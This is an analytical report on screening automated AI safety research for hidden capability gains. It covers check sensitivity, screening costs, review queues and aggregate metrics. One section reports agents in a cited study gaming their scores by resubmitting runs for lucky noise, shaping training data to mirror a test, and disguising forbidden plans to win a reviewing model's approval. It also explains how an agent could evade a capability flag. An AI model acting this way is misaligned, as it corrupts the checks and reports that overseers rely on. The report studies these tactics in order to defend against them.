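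Laboratories already run agents on a far larger scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Only some of that work concerns safety, but if 100 of those agents worked at the pace of Chen and colleagues' agents, they would produce about 10,500 methods a week. Reading each one for an hour would take about 260 people working full time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint on ordinary software at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

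Anthropic sorts its agents' activity in stages. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases, or one in 2,000, go to people. Staged sorting is therefore practical at this volume. However, the system looks for threatening behaviour, not capability gains, and Mint gives no figure for the real problems the system misses.

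### What the existing capability check can detect

The check that Chen and colleagues run on every method is close to what a quick capability score would need. It uses 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, and takes minutes on one graphics processor. A method fails if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lies entirely below the original model's.

This rule is less sensitive than it sounds. For a model that scores 60% on 200 questions, the interval extends about 6.8 points on either side, so two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 13.6 points apart. With 300 questions, the distance is 11 points. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and write that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

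All ten reported methods passed the check, although IFEval fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. MMLU was flat or higher for eight methods and GSM8K for seven. If the methods had no effect on instruction following and the ten results were independent, IFEval would fall for all ten by chance about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because the ten runs started from only five different models and used the same 200 questions, but together they are still much better evidence of a loss than any single result. Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong. The version of the paper's abstract on Anthropic's website refers to "preserving general capability", while another version has "largely preserving", which is closer to the data.

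A check that looked for gains in the same way would be just as coarse, and might miss a rise from 60% to 72% on the hypothetical benchmark used earlier to convert scores into index points. That rise is worth about six points, or more than five months of frontier progress if it carried over to frontier models.

Analysing the same answers with a paired test, instead of comparing two separate intervals, would require no extra data. If 10% to 20% of 200 answers change, the smallest significant difference is 4.4 to 6.2 points. That is about half the present limit, but still well above the one-point gains that earlier sections treated as worth knowing about.

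### Three ways to score a finding

A triage system could have a language model read the write-up, run a short test on the changed model, or repeat the experiment several times at a larger scale. The table gives rough figures for each, based on the assumptions that a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the same as one of Chen and colleagues' agents, and that their 700-question check takes ten minutes.

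| Way of scoring | Time | Cost per finding | Cost for 1,000 findings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the write-up | a minute | $0.07 | $70 | Accuracy on capability gains is unknown |
| 700 questions on the changed model | 10 minutes | $0.67 | $670 | Misses gains below 4 to 13 points |
| Ten training runs on a model 4.7 times larger, with 3,600 questions each | 6 hours, with the runs in parallel | $255 | $255,000 | Says little about models far larger still |

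#### Reading the write-up

Before any training, each agent in the Chen study writes up its method, including the training objective, data and settings. The system freezes this description before results exist, and another model rejects the method if the code does something materially different. A screening model could thus use a fairly reliable description to answer the questions on the x-risk sheet, or to estimate how much the method would change capability test scores.

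There is some evidence that language models can make forecasts of this kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts. Chen and colleagues want to extend that work so that a forecaster can identify the most promising interventions before anyone runs a long experiment.

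Triage requires predicting capability externalities, which are effects that a method's designers weren't aiming at, whereas picking the better of two ideas requires predicting their effect on the goal they were designed for. Large externalities may also be rare. The 1,601 methods could help to train a forecaster for triage, since the evaluator ran capability tests on the resulting models. The forecaster would learn little about small gains from those scores, because each score could be off by several points.

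#### Testing the changed model

Shortened benchmarks such as tinyBenchmarks and metabench keep a small, statistically chosen share of the questions in larger tests, so that a model's score on the short version predicts its score on the full one. That makes it cheaper to compare models that differ a lot. Finding a small difference between two versions of one model is harder, and how much a shorter test can help follows from the paired test:

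strength of evidence = (answers that became right − answers that became wrong) / √(answers that changed)

The strength of a result is the number of standard errors by which it differs from zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where 55 answers become right and 45 become wrong, the strength is 10/√100, or 1. If 600 of the questions are so easy or so hard that their answers never change, dropping them leaves these counts the same, so the remaining 400 give the same evidence with 40% as many questions. But cutting further, to a random 100 of those 400, leaves about 25 changed answers and a net gain of about 2.5, which reduces the strength to 2.5/√25, or 0.5.

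A shorter test loses nothing if it drops only questions that the method could not have affected. Those questions are hard to identify because designers choose which to keep based on how existing models answered them, and a new safety method may change the answers to the ones they dropped.

The subjects the tests cover also matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising benchmarks of AI research, from broad ones that matter across the economy. A method might make a model better at improving AI systems without helping it much with anything else. None of the three tests in Chen and colleagues' check measures skill at improving AI systems, although it may be the skill a triage system should watch most closely.

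#### Repeating the experiment at a larger scale

Under the earlier assumptions about variation between training runs, detecting a one-point gain 80% of the time takes about ten runs with 3,600 questions each. On a small model, that means five hours of training and nearly nine of testing. On a model 4.7 times larger, it takes about 64 hours of processor time if compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Those hours cost $255, more than the price of an hour of human review. The test would also need repeated runs of a comparison model, which the table leaves out.

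Chen and colleagues tested only their selected methods on larger models, to see whether the safety gains survived. Searching for methods directly on large models costs more. In one experiment, 12 agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 on one with 72 billion. At $4 an hour per agent, the agents' time would cost about $8,000 for each model, excluding training. Even 72 billion parameters may be too few to show gains that grow with the size of the training run.

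AI agents could do much of the work of repeating experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Repeating an experiment at a larger scale is harder, because someone has to choose new settings and decide whether a failure comes from those settings or from the method. It also needs computing power, even if the agents become cheap.

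### A queue of 1,000 findings

This example uses invented figures because Chen and colleagues did not sort their methods by capability gain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 automated findings would advance capabilities enough to deserve restricted handling, and a screen catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doesn't matter | 95 | 855 | 950 |
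| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If reviewers spend an hour on each finding, reviewing only the 135 flagged findings instead of all 1,000 reduces the cost from $150,000 to about $20,000. Only 30% of the flagged findings matter. The screen also misses ten findings that matter, which are 1.2% of the unflagged findings, compared with a rate of 5% in the whole pile. Whether those misses are acceptable depends on what they are. Missing ten small training tricks would be a minor loss, but missing a single finding as valuable as the Transformer would outweigh everything the screen caught.

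The screen in this example is quite good. With its error rates, it would score a randomly chosen finding that matters above a randomly chosen one that doesn't about 93% of the time, assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. If a language model reading write-ups managed only 75%, it would have to flag about 470 findings to catch 40 of the 50 that matter. If it flagged only 10% of the findings that don't matter, it would catch about 19 of the 50.

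The result also depends on how common important findings are. If only ten in 1,000 matter, the same screen catches eight of them and flags 99 others. More than nine out of ten flagged findings would then be harmless, and reviewers might stop reading carefully.

A second screen, such as the short benchmark run, would shorten the queue. If it had the same error rates as the first screen and its mistakes were independent, it would pass 32 of the 40 real findings and nine or ten of the 95 others. The reviewers would have about 42 findings to read, but the number of real findings missed would rise from 10 to 18. The mistakes might not be independent, since both screens could overlook an unfamiliar kind of finding.

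Even with shorter queues, the volume of findings would be a problem. At 10,500 findings a week, the first screen would flag about 1,400, which is 28 times the number of cases that Anthropic's monitoring system passes to people each week. When there are more flagged findings than people can read, the screen has to rank them, and those at the bottom may never be read. An organisation could decide in advance to keep every flagged finding private until someone has read it. This would prevent findings from being released unread when the queue is long, but it would also withhold many useful safety methods that have no capability externality.

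Reviewers also have to read some of the unflagged findings to learn how many the screen misses. If they checked only 100 of the 865, they would have a 29% chance of finding none of the ten that matter, and might wrongly conclude that the screen catches everything. Later discoveries could also reveal misses. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the share of AI-generated research outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by how much human review they received, and how long the defects took to surface. A laboratory could keep the same record for capability gains that reviewers had overlooked.

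### Many gains too small to detect

A screen treats each finding separately, so it can't catch a large effect made up of many small ones. If 200 safety findings each improved a model by 0.05 points on Epoch AI's index, each gain would equal little more than a day of frontier progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. Together, if the gains add up, they would equal 10 points, or more than eight months of progress.

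No practical test would detect the gain from one of these findings. Epoch AI's score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, over a hundred times as wide as a gain of 0.05 points. On the hypothetical benchmark used earlier, that gain would raise a score of 60% to 60.1%. If a tenth of the answers changed, detecting the increase 80% of the time would take about 785,000 questions.

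The gains are easier to detect together. Researchers could apply all 200 methods to one model and compare it with a copy that received none of them. If the gains added up, the benchmark score would rise from 60% to about 78%, and 100 questions would probably be enough to show it. Researchers could also estimate the average gain without combining the methods, which would take about 3,900 questions per method if each had its own comparison model. The total is the same 785,000 questions, but they would measure the effect of the whole collection.

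The gains probably wouldn't add up fully. When Gundlach and colleagues combined four improvements to the Transformer, the joint gain was well below the product of the separate gains, by an amount that depended on how they compared the models. If the 10 points shrank in the same proportion, 2 to 8 would be left, worth two to seven months. Chen and colleagues' findings may overlap even more, because 98% of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic idea. Two hundred variants of one method might contribute hardly more than the best of them. Chen and colleagues also point out that a method that reduces one alignment failure can make another worse.

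An accumulated gain would matter more if better models also speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each unit of capability on Epoch AI's index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which compounds to a factor of 2.4 over 10 units. They calculate that each unit would have to add at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or staff, so 10 extra units would speed up research without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. They stress that both the data and the model behind these figures are very uncertain.

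### Findings with no changed model to test

A screen based on benchmark scores would miss any finding that doesn't change a model. Agents might produce many of these, such as an explanation of why language models become sycophantic, a dataset of subtle errors, or a tool that runs experiments faster.

An indirect way to measure the value of an insight is to give it to some automated research agents and withhold it from others. Chen and colleagues did something similar by removing parts of their own system. Without the shared forum where agents read one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the safety gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%. Removing the survey of earlier research reduced the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access had no detectable effect. Each result comes from a single run, so the team calls them suggestive.

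The same design could measure a capability externality. Two groups of agents would try to improve a model's score in mathematics, and only one group would have read the new insight. With five agents working for 48 hours, each group would cost about $960 in agent time. Testing 1,000 insights against one shared comparison group would cost nearly $1 million, not counting training or the repeated runs needed to separate a real effect from luck. The test would also be capabilities research, since its best result would be a better way to raise mathematics scores, which the people running it would have to keep private.

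Datasets and tools are even harder to score, because the tester has to guess how other people will use them. For example, the code for Chen and colleagues' agents is public, and other laboratories could use a similar system to work on capability benchmarks. Scoring the ten alignment fixes would miss that possibility, which may well be the study's largest externality.

Until a practical test exists, findings of this kind need human judgement or a language model's reading of the write-up. A triage system could reserve a fixed share of reviewers' time for them, so that findings with a measurable score don't take all of it.

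### When a low score becomes a target

The estimates so far assume that nobody is trying to influence the score. That assumption would fail if researchers or agents earned funding, publication or reward for a low capability externality. Agents in the Chen study already tried to influence their own scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%), and some agents cheated in more than one way.

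In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that noise would produce a higher score. One described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting would work just as well when the agent wants a low capability score. Suppose a method has a true gain of one point, measurements vary by one point between runs, and the system flags any measured gain above one point. With a single measurement, the method avoids the flag half the time. If the agent can run the test five times and report the lowest result, the method avoids the flag 97% of the time. The remedy is to average every run and keep a record that the agent can't edit.

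Ten cases involved training data that copied the format of a test. In one of them, the agent planned to describe its new formatting exercises as generic "rather than mirrors of ifeval's specific taxonomy". IFEval is one of the three capability tests, so the agent had found a way to protect its score on the capability check. If low scores were the goal, an agent could instead damage a model's performance on a few known tests while improving everything else. A triage system could make this harder by hiding capability benchmarks from the agents, as Chen and colleagues already do with one safety benchmark for each fault. A rule that flags large changes in either direction would also catch some deliberate damage.

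In eight cases, agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. Neither these attempts nor those that copied a test format reached the top three on a leaderboard. But the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They warn that a more reward-seeking agent could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

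Other tactics involve no false statements. A researcher could report an experiment on a very small model, where a gain that grows with scale looks negligible, or split a finding worth one index point into 20 papers worth 0.05 points each, none of which any screen would flag. Chan and colleagues expect laboratories to voluntarily publish strong results on AI research benchmarks, but to omit weak ones or report them selectively. Laboratories could be just as selective with externality scores, publishing the low ones because those would look better.

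Accurate scores carry a different risk, because a list of safety findings ranked by capability gain is also a list of the most promising ideas for capabilities research. A laboratory that wanted faster progress, or anyone who stole the list, could pursue the highest-ranked findings first. The reviewers who decide which findings to restrict would therefore need to restrict the ranking too, even from colleagues who work on capabilities.

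### Tracking the balance in aggregate

Instead of scoring each finding, one can measure whether automation is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. Chan and colleagues propose this as part of a set of 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and development. They expect that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Three of the metrics would help most with this comparison:

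- **Tests of research ability.** Companies would give AI systems both safety tasks and capabilities tasks, and compare how quickly they improve at each. This is fairly easy, but most existing tests cover software engineering, and scores may not reflect messy real projects.
- **Staff surveys.** Companies would regularly ask researchers how much AI tools speed up their work, then compare safety teams with, for example, the teams that pretrain models. This is cheap, but people often misjudge their own productivity.
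- **Controlled trials.** People working alone, AI systems working alone, and mixed teams would all attempt the same research tasks. This gives firmer evidence at a much higher cost, and results from different years are hard to compare because the human participants change.

The proposals also include the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability, and the number of researchers on each team. Because some of these figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect certain metrics confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would help show to what extent better models are speeding up research.

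Anthropic has begun to publish related numbers. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The difference could mean that automation currently favours safety, or that AI-driven safety experiments use more computing power than safety work led by people. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. The shares also measure only what goes into the research, so they wouldn't show whether a safety project ended up advancing capabilities.

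Chan and colleagues' metrics have a similar gap. They could show that safety teams work twice as fast as before and capabilities teams three times as fast, but not how much of the capabilities progress came from the safety teams' ideas. Measuring that would take something like the combined test of 200 methods. Every few months, a laboratory could train one copy of a model with all the safety findings it had adopted and one without them, then compare the two on a broad set of capability tests. This would require extra training runs, but far fewer than testing every finding separately. The comparison would still leave out insights and tools.

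Estimates from inside a laboratory are also rough. According to Globaia's summary, METR conducted an evaluation inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty. An estimate with such a wide range could not show whether safety findings had contributed a few percent of the speedup.
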